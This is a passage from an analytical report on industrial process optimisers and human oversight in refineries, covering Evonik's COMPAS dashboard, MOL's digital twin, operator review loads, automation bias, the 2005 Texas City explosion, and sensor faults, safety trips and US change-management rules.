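A million scenarios also give coarser coverage than one might expect. If ten inputs matter, testing every combination of just four values for each takes 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, scenarios. The surrogate has to interpolate between those values.

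COMPAS continuously receives plant measurements, so its recommendations start from current conditions. Neither Evonik nor Chemical Processing, which summarised the October 2026 paper on the method, mentions regular updates to the simulator itself, so the simulator may not be live. COMPAS uses a learned surrogate, with no sign of RL, and a person enters every change.

Much of the saving seems to come from a smaller purity margin. Operators traditionally made the product purer than necessary to be sure of meeting the specification, while COMPAS looks for the point where the product just meets it. As with the flash point at Big West Oil, a small prediction error can then put the product off specification. Evonik's researchers report that the product stayed within its defined limits, so any errors so far have apparently been too small to cause this.

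### What a 6 per cent fall can show

Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use fell by 6 per cent on average after Evonik introduced the dashboard. Evonik's article reports a fall of about 6 per cent in specific steam use, which normally means steam per tonne of product. The two figures are consistent only if production stayed about the same.

Suppose a column needs 20 tonnes of steam a day whatever its load, plus 0.16 tonnes for each tonne of feed. At 500 tonnes of feed a day, it uses 100 tonnes of steam. Once operators start using the dashboard, it uses 94 tonnes, but the feed has also dropped to 480. Daily steam use has fallen by 6 per cent, but steam per tonne of feed has fallen by only 2.1 per cent. The column would have needed 96.8 tonnes at the lower feed without the dashboard, so the dashboard can account for at most 2.8 of the 6 tonnes saved.

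An engineer can make this correction by fitting a formula for steam use to data from before the change, then comparing its predictions with actual use afterwards. The formula should include feed rate, feed composition and weather. It cannot correct for things nobody recorded. For example, operators may have paid more attention to steam because of the sharp rise in energy prices that Evonik mentions. Cleaning an exchanger during the same period would also save steam.

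The before-and-after comparison therefore shows that steam use fell and the product remained acceptable, but not how much of the fall came from the model. Even a dashboard that only displayed steam use might have saved some steam.

Evonik also reports that CO₂ emissions fell by more than 8.8 per cent in the initial applications. If all the emissions came from the same steam, made in the same way, they would have fallen by 6 per cent too. The larger figure must include something else, perhaps a change in fuel or the second COMPAS application, in a process that joins butenes into heavier molecules. The team forecasts long-term savings of 9 to 18 per cent.

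A better test would switch the recommendations on and off in randomly chosen weeks. If daily steam use varies by about 8 per cent around its average and the days are independent, 32 days with recommendations and 32 without would measure the difference with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Real days are not independent, so the trial would have to run longer. Operators would also remember some of the recommendations during the weeks without them, which would make the saving look smaller than it is.

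Evonik's separate pilot with Imubit in Singapore is also advisory. It focuses on predicting catalyst life, and the two companies will establish performance baselines and ways to measure results alongside the trial, according to GlobeNewswire.

### Sending the results automatically

Evonik is developing a link that would send the COMPAS results to the plant's control systems, according to Chemical Processing. The company has done this before with real-time optimisation, which Powder & Bulk Solids (2015) reported it had introduced in selected plants. Evonik described that system as continuously calculating the best operating condition from plant data and market prices, then sending the result to advanced process control. Sending the output of a learned surrogate would be new.

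Operators' reasons for rejecting recommendations during the two years of advisory use could provide the rules for that link. If operators often reject advice because an analyser is out for calibration, the link can block changes that rely on that analyser. If they reject it because a maintenance crew is working on a pump, which the software cannot check, someone has to enter that information. Evonik has not published how often operators reject advice or why.

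The link would also need to detect conditions that the million scenarios didn't cover. Checking each input against its simulated range would not be enough, because two values can each be within range but form a combination that the simulations never included.

### The digital shadow at MOL

The Hungarian oil company MOL is working towards a closed loop in stages. *Building Fully Integrated Digital Twin for Refinery Operations* (Palotai, Kis and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital shadow, which receives plant data automatically but leaves people to make any changes. The example is an olefin conversion unit, which makes propylene, a raw material for plastics. Lummus, the American company that licenses the process, builds the steady-state models, and Emerson turns the results into control strategies.

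The proof of concept is meant to collect and prepare plant data automatically, optimise the unit's economics once a day and give the resulting recommendations to a person. The team also wants to validate the recommendations on the real plant and feed what they learn back into the models. No trial results appear to be public.

The benefits in the slides are estimates. They include 1,000 tonnes a year more product, a gain of 1 per cent that Lummus has confirmed, and 8 per cent lower use of steam and electricity than at start-up, over the first six years. The slides also link an electricity saving of 2,200 gigajoules a year to buying 1,000 tonnes less natural gas. These two figures are inconsistent, because a power station that is 50 per cent efficient needs only about 90 tonnes of gas to generate that much electricity. The rest of the gas saving may come from saved steam, or a unit may be wrong.

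MOL assigns maintenance of the models to named owners. Process experts handle changes to the models, and filters exclude data from conditions where a model is not valid. The team monitors the models' accuracy and recalibrates them when it declines. PTQ (2026) describes a more automated approach for refinery digital twins, in which a health index measures how far each model's predictions are from plant data. When the index passes a threshold, the system starts a recalibration and notifies the engineers.

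Automatic recalibration can make a faulty instrument harder to notice. If a steam meter starts reading 5 per cent low, the model's predictions no longer match its readings and the health index gets worse. Recalibration then fits the model to the false readings and the index recovers, but the optimiser now relies on a model that underestimates the steam the unit needs. An engineer should therefore check the instruments before accepting the new parameters.

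### Testing the route as well as the destination

A steady-state optimiser calculates the plant's final operating point but not how the plant gets there. Suppose a reactor runs at 300 °C and trips at 310. The optimiser recommends more heat, which adds 12 degrees within five minutes, and more cooling, which removes 8 degrees but takes half an hour to work. The predicted final temperature is 304 °C. If an operator makes both changes together, the temperature first rises to almost 312 and the reactor trips. Making the cooling change first avoids this.

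An operator who sees only the final prediction of 304 °C has little reason to object. MOL's design for the full digital twin therefore includes a dynamic check. The models take about 90 inputs and produce 25 setpoints and some other parameters. Before these outputs reach the plant, the program tests them on what is essentially an operator training simulator, with an offline copy of the control system and a dynamic model of the unit. Palotai and colleagues consider this test essential to avoid trips and the loss of money and credibility.

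The check also provides a second prediction of the final temperatures. The steady-state and dynamic models come from different suppliers, so a large difference between their predictions could reveal an error in one of them, unless both rely on the same faulty data.

### What a reviewer can catch

Operators know things that are not in the model, such as that a valve sticks below 30 per cent, a pump needs a new seal or a product tank is almost full. They can also recognise an implausible move, such as a large cut in cooling on a hot afternoon. The software behind a heat-recovery monitoring system described in Refining India (2026) uses this knowledge by flagging ambiguous signals for people to review instead of acting on them.

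A reviewer cannot recalculate an optimum with 25 setpoints, because 300 pairs of settings might affect each other. The reviewer can only judge whether the predicted result looks acceptable, and that prediction normally comes from the model that produced the recommendation. In *Real‐time optimization using machine learning models*, Wolf and Engell (2023) trained a neural surrogate to allocate steam in a large isocyanate plant. They name model-plant mismatch as one of the two main problems of real-time optimization in practice. If the surrogate overestimates purity, the screen shows an acceptable purity next to the bad recommendation.

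Suppose 1 per cent of recommendations are bad, half because of equipment faults that operators know about and half because of model errors. Operators catch 90 per cent of the bad recommendations caused by equipment faults and 10 per cent of those caused by model errors. At 96 recommendations a day, the plant would receive about one bad recommendation a day without review and one every two days with it. If the operators also reject 5 per cent of the good recommendations, about nine in ten of their rejections are mistakes. A manager who looks only at the rejection record might conclude that operators should accept more recommendations, which would let more bad ones through.

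A dashboard could improve these odds by showing the model's predictions for the last ten accepted changes beside the plant's actual results. If purity came out lower than predicted in eight of the ten, the operator would have reason to doubt the next prediction.

### Automation bias and lost skill

People who work with a usually reliable automated aid tend to trust it even when they have evidence against it. This is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it with students in a simulated flight task (*Does automation bias decision-making?*). When the aid failed to report events, the students using it missed about two in five of them, while students working without an aid missed almost none. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most students followed it, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

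Students are not experienced refinery operators, and a flight simulator presents events faster than a distillation column, so the numbers should not be applied to a plant. But in both settings, a person with other work to do gets a recommendation that is nearly always right and can check other instruments that could contradict it.

Experience does not necessarily solve the problem, because it fades. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation does the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and take over when it fails. But people keep their manual skills by using them and understand a process partly by controlling it, so after some years of monitoring, an expert may be out of practice when a failure demands unusual skill. Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person can stay attentive to a display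 for only about half an hour if little happens on it.

Her point about checking decisions applies to optimisers. A computer does the task because it can weigh more variables than a person, and do so faster. The operator therefore cannot verify each decision as it is made, and can only judge at a higher level whether the results are acceptable.

In advisory mode, operators still enter the changes, so they lose less practice than under automatic control. But entering recommended values gives them little practice at choosing values themselves. According to PTQ, Big West Oil has operators practise on offline copies of the optimiser's controllers. Trainers introduce upsets such as a loss of cooling or a limit on reflux, and operators enter their responses, competing to bring the unit back to a stable, profitable state with the product in specification.

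This gives operators practice at recovery, which they might otherwise get only in a real upset, but they practise on the optimiser's own model. If that model responds to a loss of cooling more mildly than the real column does, operators learn to react too slowly and become less likely to notice the model's mistake. Training on a separate dynamic simulator, like the one in MOL's design, would reduce this risk.

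### Ninety-six reviews a day

Operators used to adjust the ENEOS column every 15 minutes. If a system made recommendations at that pace, an operator would have to review four an hour, or 48 in a 12-hour shift. If a proper review takes three minutes, the reviews would take 12 minutes of every hour. That may be acceptable for one column, but an operator with five such columns would spend the whole hour on reviews.

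Operators also have to respond to alarms. EEMUA 191, a guideline from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, recommends no more than one alarm every ten minutes for each operator in steady operation, or 144 a day. An operator at that limit who also had 96 reviews a day would have 240 demands to respond to, or one every six minutes on average. This would not breach the guideline, which doesn't cover reviews, and reviews are usually less urgent than alarms. But an operator near the alarm limit has little time left for careful review.

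The Petromidia refinery in Romania once far exceeded that limit. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*, Emerson says its software helped cut the site's alarms from more than 2 million a month, or about 46 a minute, to fewer than 50,000 a month. At the guideline's maximum of 4,320 alarms per operator in a 30-day month, 2 million alarms would require more than 460 operators on duty at all times, while 50,000 would require about 12.

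Emerson says the refinery now meets the guideline. The figures are for the whole site, and the number of operator positions is not given, so the claim is plausible but hard to check. An average can also hide bursts, since an operator who gets no alarms for nine hours and 60 in the tenth still averages one every ten minutes.

Petromidia's engineers reduced the load by finding the few alarms that caused most of the activity and checking proposed changes to them against plant data. The same approach could work for recommendations. If most of the 96 daily changes would save almost nothing, the software could show only those that would save more than a set amount, which would leave people more time to review each one.

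### Approving moves, ranges or versions

Operators can set targets for the software instead of approving each move. At Petromidia, they set targets for product quality, and the advanced process control calculates the settings for each unit every minute. That is 1,440 calculations a day per unit, far too many to review. This system is conventional, but a learned optimiser could work within similar bounds.

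The table compares three things a person could approve. The frequencies are only illustrative.

| Approval of | How often | What the reviewer can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move | 96 times a day | Known equipment faults, implausible changes | Model errors, fatigue, outdated approvals |
| An operating range | Weekly, or when equipment changes | Whether the limits suit the plant's present condition | Bad combinations or sequences within the range |
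| A new policy version | A few times a year | Behaviour in thousands of simulated and recorded situations | Faults and conditions that arise after approval |

Approving a range takes less time and lets the reviewer think about the equipment instead of the latest number. But separate ranges for 25 setpoints allow 2²⁵, or more than 33 million, combinations of minimums and maximums. Setting several to their minimums at once can be unsafe even if each minimum is safe on its own. The approval should include limits on combinations, such as a minimum total cooling, and on how fast the setpoints may move. It should also expire, because a range approved for a clean exchanger may be wrong once the exchanger fouls.

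A team approving a new version of the policy can spend weeks replaying old upsets and checking the policy against a second simulator. Someone approving individual moves four times an hour has no time for this. But the team's one approval covers thousands of moves, and the team cannot foresee new faults, such as a valve that starts sticking a month later.

A new version can be hard to define, because an optimiser that runs a live simulator can change its recommendations with every parameter update. A site could require approval whenever a parameter moves by more than, say, 5 per cent. The crude oil parameters in the Brazilian RTO package often jumped by up to 20 per cent between runs, so under that rule the engineers would have received requests throughout the day, but they would also have seen that the updates were unstable.

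These approvals work best together. Engineers approve each version of the optimiser, the shift approves the range for current conditions, and operators review only the moves that exceed a set size or rely on a doubtful instrument. Any of them may stop the optimiser.

### The case for closing the loop

A recommendation can become wrong while it waits for an operator's approval. Suppose a richer feed arrives at 8:00 and lasts until noon, and the right setting for it saves one tonne of steam an hour. If the operator enters the setting at 9:00, the plant saves three of the possible four tonnes. But an operator who is busy until 12:30 and enters it then is applying it to a different feed, which may result in off-specification product. Recommendations should therefore expire, although the plant loses any saving that an expired one would have brought.

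Different shifts may also treat the advice differently. If two of four shift teams follow it and the other two return to their usual settings, the plant gets about half the benefit, and the change of settings disturbs it whenever a team that follows the advice hands over to one that doesn't, or the reverse. Closed-loop control applies the same rule on every shift.

If an operator accepts only some of the recommended settings, the result can be worse than if they had rejected them all. On a column like Evonik's, the software might recommend less steam and a lower pressure, because C4 hydrocarbons separate more easily at lower pressure. If the operator cuts the steam but keeps the old pressure, the column has too little heat for that pressure and the product becomes less pure. A dashboard could prevent this by recalculating the remaining settings whenever the operator rejects one.

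Imubit argues that without a live optimiser, operators make economic decisions with outdated information or none. Planners calculate the value of relaxing each limit as an average over weeks to months, and those values no longer apply when the plant moves to a different product or schedule. Imubit sells closed-loop optimisers, but its description of planning is fair. Its argument supports giving operators live information as much as removing them from the decision.

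How much a delay matters depends on how often the best operating point changes. In a daily optimisation like MOL's, an hour of careful review takes about 4 per cent of the day, which is worthwhile if it catches a bad setpoint. For a column that needs a new setting every 15 minutes, the same hour would cover four recommendations, and all but the last would be out of date. Closed-loop control within an approved range makes more sense there, provided the operator has time to notice and correct a bad move.

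### What people still approve at Borouge

The petrochemical company Borouge and the control-system supplier Honeywell have tested software that does more than optimise setpoints. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reported that they had completed a proof of concept in live production at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. The results suggest the software could raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, cut downtime by 20 per cent and reduce operating costs by up to 15 per cent, but these are projections, given without a baseline or a definition of efficiency.

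In June, Honeywell introduced the platform as Experion Cognition. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the platform makes both recommendations and automated decisions, and its AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. People therefore still decide on at least some recommendations. The companies have not said publicly which actions need approval, what limits apply to the others, how an operator stops an agent, or whether the agents use RL or a live simulator.

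Removing operator approval is harder in abnormal situations than in steady operation. Abnormal situations are rarer, so there is less data to learn from, and instruments are more likely to be wrong. But they also leave less time to ask for approval. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes a related Honeywell product that only advises operators. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead. If an operator needs three minutes to review the advice and the plant needs five to respond, a five-minute warning is too short for the operator but just long enough for an automatic action.

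Honeywell also expects the platform to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. This would help companies whose experienced staff are retiring, but it would also create the situation Bainbridge described, in which people with little practice must take over when the automation fails to handle a problem. For example, an operator might be given a second unit because the agents handle most disturbances. If a shared fault, such as a loss of cooling water, then upset both units and control returned to the operator, they would have two emergencies to manage and less experience of either. Before giving anyone a second unit, Borouge could test this on a training simulator by switching the agents off during an upset and measuring how long operators take to recover both units.

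## Texas City 2005: false readings and the limits of safety trips

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The investigation shows in detail how false measurements can mislead people for hours. The unit had no learned optimiser or live simulator, and an operator controlled the critical valve by hand, but an optimiser would have received the same measurements.

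The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reviewed five years of control-system records and tested the failed instruments. According to its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the accident happened while operators were restarting the raffinate splitter, a 52-metre-tall distillation column that separates a gasoline ingredient into a light and a heavy product.

### How the column filled

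The column's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom and could not measure levels above about 2.7 metres. During the night, an operator filled the column until the transmitter read 99 per cent, by which point the true level was about 4 metres. The written procedure called for 50 per cent, but crews usually went higher because the level tended to swing during start-ups, and too low a level could damage the furnace that heated the liquid.

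The day crew restarted the feed at 9:51 a.m. The control board operator believed he had been told not to send the heavy product to storage, so he kept the column's outlet valve closed. Liquid flowed into the column for three hours with almost none leaving.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level according to the reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the night filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
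| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The reading fell because of the way the transmitter worked. It measured how much the liquid buoyed up a body hanging in it. Once liquid covered this body completely, more liquid made no difference, and the reading depended only on the liquid's density. The CSB's test results fit a simple formula:

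reading = specific gravity / 0.705

Cold raffinate has a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.67, which gives a reading of 95 per cent. As the furnace heated the liquid to about 150 °C, its specific gravity fell to 0.55 and the reading to 78 per cent, which is what the transmitter showed shortly before the column overflowed. The data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from 1975, when the column processed a different liquid.

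At 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled over the top of the tower into the vapour pipe. Its weight roughly tripled the pressure at the relief valves, 45 metres below. The valves opened and, over six minutes, released about 196,000 litres into a drum with a stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a flammable cloud, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. The people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the drum.

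### What the operators could see

The column had two high-level alarms. The first, which used the transmitter, sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. Operators were used to it, because the level had passed that alarm point 65 times in 19 start-ups. The second alarm had its own switch, set at about 78 per cent, but worn and misaligned parts kept it from working. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.

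Other instruments were also unreliable. The column's sight glass had been too dirty to read for years. The outlet flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day while the valve was shut. The drum's high-level alarm failed, probably because its float had a hole in it. Technicians tested that alarm by pushing the float up with a rod, which showed that the switch worked but didn't test whether liquid would lift the float.

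The control system displayed the flow into the unit on one screen and the flow out on another, and did not calculate the difference. The operator was also running two other units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He expected the level to fall as the column warmed up, and the falling reading matched that expectation. Automation bias does not explain his mistake, since no program was advising him.

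BP's investigators put much of the blame on staff who had not followed procedures, as EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported. They also named the design of the drum and stack as a critical factor, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). The CSB found that crews had also departed from the procedure in most earlier start-ups, and that managers had neither corrected the underlying problems nor updated the procedure.

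### Whether automatic control would have helped

An ordinary level controller might have prevented this accident. The procedure required one, with a setpoint of 50 per cent. The readings that morning were wrong, but they were all between 78 and 97 per cent, so the controller would have kept the outlet valve open and drained the column, provided the storage tanks had room.

With a setpoint of 98 per cent, close to the level at which the crew restarted the column, the same controller would have kept the valve shut to raise the level. The reading was below 98 per cent all morning, so the valve would have stayed shut until the column overflowed.

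A setpoint closer to the limit leaves less room for measurement error, as does a narrower surge margin on a compressor. A policy trained on this unit's records might well have chosen a high setpoint. The level had risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 start-ups without yet causing a disaster, while low levels could shut down or damage the furnace. The operators had learned from the same experience.

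### What a mass balance would have shown

A live simulator that accepted the level reading would have started its calculations with 2.4 metres of liquid in the column. One that also tracked the flows could have exposed the error.

The feed was about 20,000 barrels a day, or 132 cubic metres an hour, and the column's cross-section was 11.4 square metres, so with the outlet closed the level rose by about 11.6 metres an hour. At that rate, it would have risen 16.5 metres in the 85 minutes to 11:16 a.m., from 4 metres to about 20, which matches the CSB's figure.

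Subtracting the false outlet flow of 4,100 barrels a day from the inflow still leaves a level rise of 9.2 metres an hour, or 1.5 metres in ten minutes. That is the transmitter's whole span, yet its reading hardly moved. Even with the false outlet flow, a program comparing the calculated rise with the reading could have raised an alarm by about 10 a.m., more than three hours before the overflow.

By 11:16 the balance would have shown about 149 cubic metres of liquid unaccounted for, a quarter of the column's volume. The operator's explanation was roughly that the liquid was filling pipes and other vessels, but a simple check on the size of that equipment would have ruled this out.

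Displaying a mass balance summary doesn't require machine learning or a detailed simulator. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommended such displays in 1997, after a similar accident at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales. Operators there had pumped liquid into a column for several hours while its outlet was shut and the instruments showed false information.

A balance shows that at least one reading is wrong but not which one. To find out which, engineers need another measurement, preferably one that works on a different principle, because two transmitters calibrated from the same outdated data sheet would make the same error. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the column would have worked. Cold raffinate adds about 0.066 bar per metre, so 20 metres of it would have added about 1.3 bar, while the level on the display would have added 0.2 bar.

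### How model updating can hide the error

Data reconciliation, which adjusts readings to satisfy the balances, can either reveal a false level or cover it up. Suppose a program trusts the level reading, which is almost steady, and expects errors of about 400 barrels a day in each flow meter. The meters read 20,000 barrels a day in and 4,100 out, but the column seems neither to fill nor to empty. The smallest corrections that close the balance lower the feed and raise the outflow by 7,950 each, to 12,050.

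Each correction is about 20 times the expected error. The sum of the squared errors is about 790, compared with a normal value of around 1. A program that checks this sum should reject the data. Without this check, the optimiser receives corrected flows that balance perfectly across the column but that no meter measured.

Automatic parameter updating can remove even this warning, as in the example of the steam meter that reads low. Engineers sometimes let a model adjust an offset for a meter they don't trust. If the model sets the outlet meter's offset to 15,900 barrels a day, the balance closes exactly and the sum of squared errors falls to zero, even though the model then has 20,000 barrels a day flowing through a closed valve.

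Limits on the parameters can prevent this. No working flow meter is off by 15,900 barrels a day when it reads 4,100, so the program should treat such an offset as a fault and stop updating. It can also compare the flow with the valve position.

A slow error is harder to catch. If a meter drifts by 1 per cent a week and the program accepts changes of up to 5 per cent at each weekly update, no update will raise an alarm, but after 20 weeks the meter will be wrong by about 20 per cent. The program should therefore also limit the total change since someone last calibrated the instrument.

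### Frozen sensors and stale data

A frozen sensor keeps sending the same value whatever happens in the plant. This had happened in another column of the same Texas City unit in 1994. The level reading reached 91 per cent and stayed there while operators tried for 24 hours to lower the level. A blockage at the bottom pumps was causing the column to fill, and the relief valves eventually opened.

Real measurements normally fluctuate a little, so a program can flag a reading that has not changed for some time. That test would have detected the 1994 failure but not the one in 2005, when the false reading fell smoothly and plausibly. It can also give false alarms if the data system stores a new value only after a large change, as Big West Oil's did before the company had to alter its data compression.

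A frozen sensor is especially harmful if the program estimates each instrument's error from its recent fluctuations. A frozen reading doesn't fluctuate, so it appears the most accurate in the plant, and reconciliation adjusts the good readings to match it.

Stale data come from a working sensor but arrive late. If a connection fails, a data server may go on supplying the last value it received. A time stamp on every measurement lets the optimiser reject old values. The age limit should depend on how fast the plant can change. If a level can rise by 11.6 metres an hour and the margin is half a metre, data more than about two and a half minutes old are too old to rely on. However, a frozen sensor sends its old value with a new time stamp, so the program has to check for both faults.

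Averaged data also lags behind current conditions. Petronor's two-hour averages suit a hydrogen network that changes slowly. But in a column filling as fast as the Texas City splitter, a two-hour average of even perfectly accurate level readings would be 11.6 metres below the current level.

### Start-ups outside the model's range

The mass balance was easy to calculate, but the last minutes before the overflow were hard to model. The CSB concluded that standard distillation programs, both steady-state and dynamic, could not accurately model the column because no distillation was taking place. Liquid covered the trays, no vapour left the top, and nobody knew how vapour would behave on flooded trays. The investigators instead used a spreadsheet for the mass balance, a formula for the expansion of the liquid and a qualitative judgement about bubbles.

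At 1:02 p.m. the outflow from the column matched the feed and soon exceeded it, so the amount of material in the column began to fall. The level kept rising because the liquid was expanding and forming bubbles as it got hotter. Opening the outlet had added to the heating, since a heat exchanger used the hot product leaving the column to warm the incoming feed. An optimiser with a model of normal operation would have predicted a falling level.

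Many live simulators would fail to converge in such conditions, which is at least a clear signal to stop. A neural network policy would still produce an output, and any check on whether conditions resemble its training data would rely on the same instruments. A level reading of 78 per cent is ordinary, so false readings could cause the check to classify a dangerous start-up as normal.

The simplest protection is to keep the optimiser off until the unit is running normally and someone has checked the critical instruments. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, found from 15 years of data that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation. Keeping the optimiser off during start-ups avoids using it in the riskiest period, but operators then get no help from it when their workload is highest.

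### Why a trip needs its own sensors

The splitter had no automatic trip for high level and relied on operators to respond to alarms. After Milford Haven, the HSE had recommended an automatic safety device, such as one that shuts off the feed, to prevent overfilling.

A trip connected to the splitter's existing transmitter would not have helped. With a limit of 100 per cent, it would never have acted, because the highest reading was 99 per cent. A trip works as a separate layer of protection only if it does not fail for the same reason as the controls.

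The international standard for these systems is IEC 61511, and IEC (2017) is a consolidated edition of its first part. According to Emerson Automation Experts, a blog by the control-system supplier Emerson, the standard bars ordinary controls from using a trip's sensor if the sensor's failure would both disable the control and create the need for the trip, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

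The blog gives the example of a refinery furnace with a single flow transmitter, which served both the flow controller and the low-flow trip. Suppose that transmitter sticks at a value above the setpoint. The controller closes the valve to reduce the flow, and the tubes begin to overheat. The trip does not activate, because it relies on the same transmitter, which still shows a high flow.

A learned optimiser can create the same problem less visibly. It may use dozens of measurements, some only to update parameters in its simulator. If one of them comes from a trip's sensor, a fault in that sensor could change a parameter and cause the optimiser to move a setpoint towards the limit that the trip is supposed to guard. Engineers therefore need to trace where each trip sensor's readings are used in the simulator as well as in the controllers. The optimiser should also be unable to change a trip's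 limit or switch the trip off.

### More demands on the same trip

A demand is an occasion on which a trip has to act. If the trip's failures are independent of whatever caused the demand, then

unprotected events per year = demands per year × probability that the trip fails

With 0.1 demands a year and a trip that fails once in 100 demands, the expected rate is 0.001 unprotected events a year, or one in 1,000 years. If an optimiser runs the unit closer to its limits and demands rise to 0.5 a year, the same trip allows 0.005 unprotected events a year, or one in 200 years, which is five times the original rate. To restore that original rate, the trip could fail no more than once in 500 demands.

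Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, an unsigned guidance text, states the general principle that control system failures should not place more demands on a protective system than its designers anticipated. The same limit should apply to an optimiser that is working correctly. An optimiser could instead reduce demands by keeping the plant steadier, so a site needs to measure its effect on the number of demands.

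That takes a long time if it counts only trips. At 0.5 demands a year, there is a 37 per cent chance of none in the first two years, so their absence would prove little. It is quicker to count how often measurements pass a warning level set well before the trip point, and how long they stay past it.

Shared sensors can increase risk more than extra demands do. Suppose the rate is again 0.1 demands a year, but one demand in 20 comes from a sensor fault that also disables the trip. These faults add 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 unprotected events a year. The trip fails on 1% of the other demands, which adds 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.001. The total is roughly 0.006 a year, or one event in about 170 years, which is worse than the result of the fivefold rise in demands.

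The figure of one failure in 100 also depends on testing. If a trip develops a hidden fault at a rate of 0.02 a year and technicians test it every year, the fault has been present for half a year on average when they find it. The chance that the trip is out of order at a given moment is then about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. With a test every five years, the chance rises to about 0.05, and with 0.5 demands a year the plant can expect an unprotected event every 40 years. A test that misses the fault, such as pushing up a float with a rod, does not reduce the time that fault stays hidden.

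### Hazards that no trip covers

Trips act on measurements that change within seconds or minutes, so they miss damage that develops over years while every reading stays normal. Four months after the explosion, a pipe failed at the same refinery and caused a fire that reportedly did $30 million of damage. In a safety bulletin, the CSB traced the failure to a carbon steel elbow that hot hydrogen had severely weakened. The elbow should have been alloy steel, which would have resisted the hydrogen, but no pressure or temperature trip could have detected the wrong metal.

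An optimiser can speed up slow damage while staying within every limit it has been given. Suppose a pipe can safely lose 3 millimetres of its wall, corrodes by 0.2 millimetres a year and is inspected every eight years. It would last 15 years. If the optimiser raises the temperature to increase profit and corrosion triples, the pipe lasts five years and can fail before anyone inspects it. Limiting the hours at high temperature, or inspecting more often when the temperature rises, would deal with this, but only if someone tells the corrosion engineers about the change.

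Slow damage also changes the limits. In 2003, BP lowered the splitter's maximum working pressure from about 4.8 to 2.8 bar because of corrosion. An optimiser that kept the old value would have allowed pressures at which the relief valves open.

Fouling creates a similar problem. Running a furnace hotter may earn more today but mean it needs cleaning two months earlier, and a reward that covers only the next few hours doesn't include that cost.

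Off-specification product is another hazard that no trip prevents, because trips protect the plant's equipment. Diesel with too low a flash point can be a fire risk in a customer's tank. The refinery may not know the flash point is too low until a laboratory result arrives hours later, so it needs a rule that holds the product back until then.

### What the accident record can show

The Texas City and Milford Haven accidents involved conventional controls and instruments, so they can't show how often optimisers contribute to accidents. But accidents of this kind still happen. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the CSB linked Texas City to a later fatal naphtha release and fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

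If no accident report named a learned optimiser as a cause, that would be weak evidence of safety, because few plants let one act without approval. If 50 installations had each run for four years without a serious accident, the true rate of serious accidents could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent per installation per year, at 95 per cent confidence. Conventional MPC and RTO have been in use for much longer, so their record could be more informative, provided that accident reports mention them.

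Many dangerous events are never reported. Between early 2003 and the explosion, the pressure in the splitter rose above the relief valves' settings during two start-ups, and the valves probably released vapour to the drum. Nobody investigated either event, and the CSB found them only because it examined old control-system data after the explosion, which killed 15 people.

An investigation can also overlook the optimiser. Suppose an optimiser gradually raises a reactor's temperature, which shortens the time between a loss of cooling and dangerous overheating from ten minutes to four. Months later a cooling pump fails, and the operators need six minutes to respond. Investigators will probably blame the pump and perhaps the operators. To find the optimiser's part, they would have to work out what would have happened at the old temperature, which they could do only if the site had recorded the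 optimiser's versions, inputs and setpoint changes.

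## Approval and connection rules in the United States and Europe

A US refinery can normally let an optimiser change its setpoints without a government agency's permission, but the federal process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires the employer to review changes to a hazardous process before making them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the rule, and the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* gives the text as of August 2026.

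The rule covers any process with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place, with some exceptions, so most refinery units fall under it. It exempts remote facilities that employees visit only periodically. An unmanned compressor station may therefore be exempt even if it runs the same optimiser as a staffed one, although federal pipeline rules may apply.

### What counts as a change

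The employer must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which means a replacement that satisfies the design specification, such as a new valve of the same type. Before any other change, the procedures must address:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
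- any new operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer decides who that is. Operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects must be told about it and trained before the process starts up. If the change alters the plant's documented safety information, which includes the safe upper and lower limits, the employer must update that information and do another safety review before start-up. The US Environmental Protection Agency has an almost identically worded rule, which J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) reproduces.

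For a policy like the one at ENEOS, the technical basis would include the tests against recorded plant data. The safety review would have to cover what the policy does when the level reading is wrong, and operators would need new procedures for switching the policy off and running the column without it.

The rule dates from 1992 and doesn't mention learned software. Its Appendix C, which gives more detailed but non-mandatory guidance, includes "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. It also lets operators vary conditions within the established limits, but requires review and approval for operation outside them.

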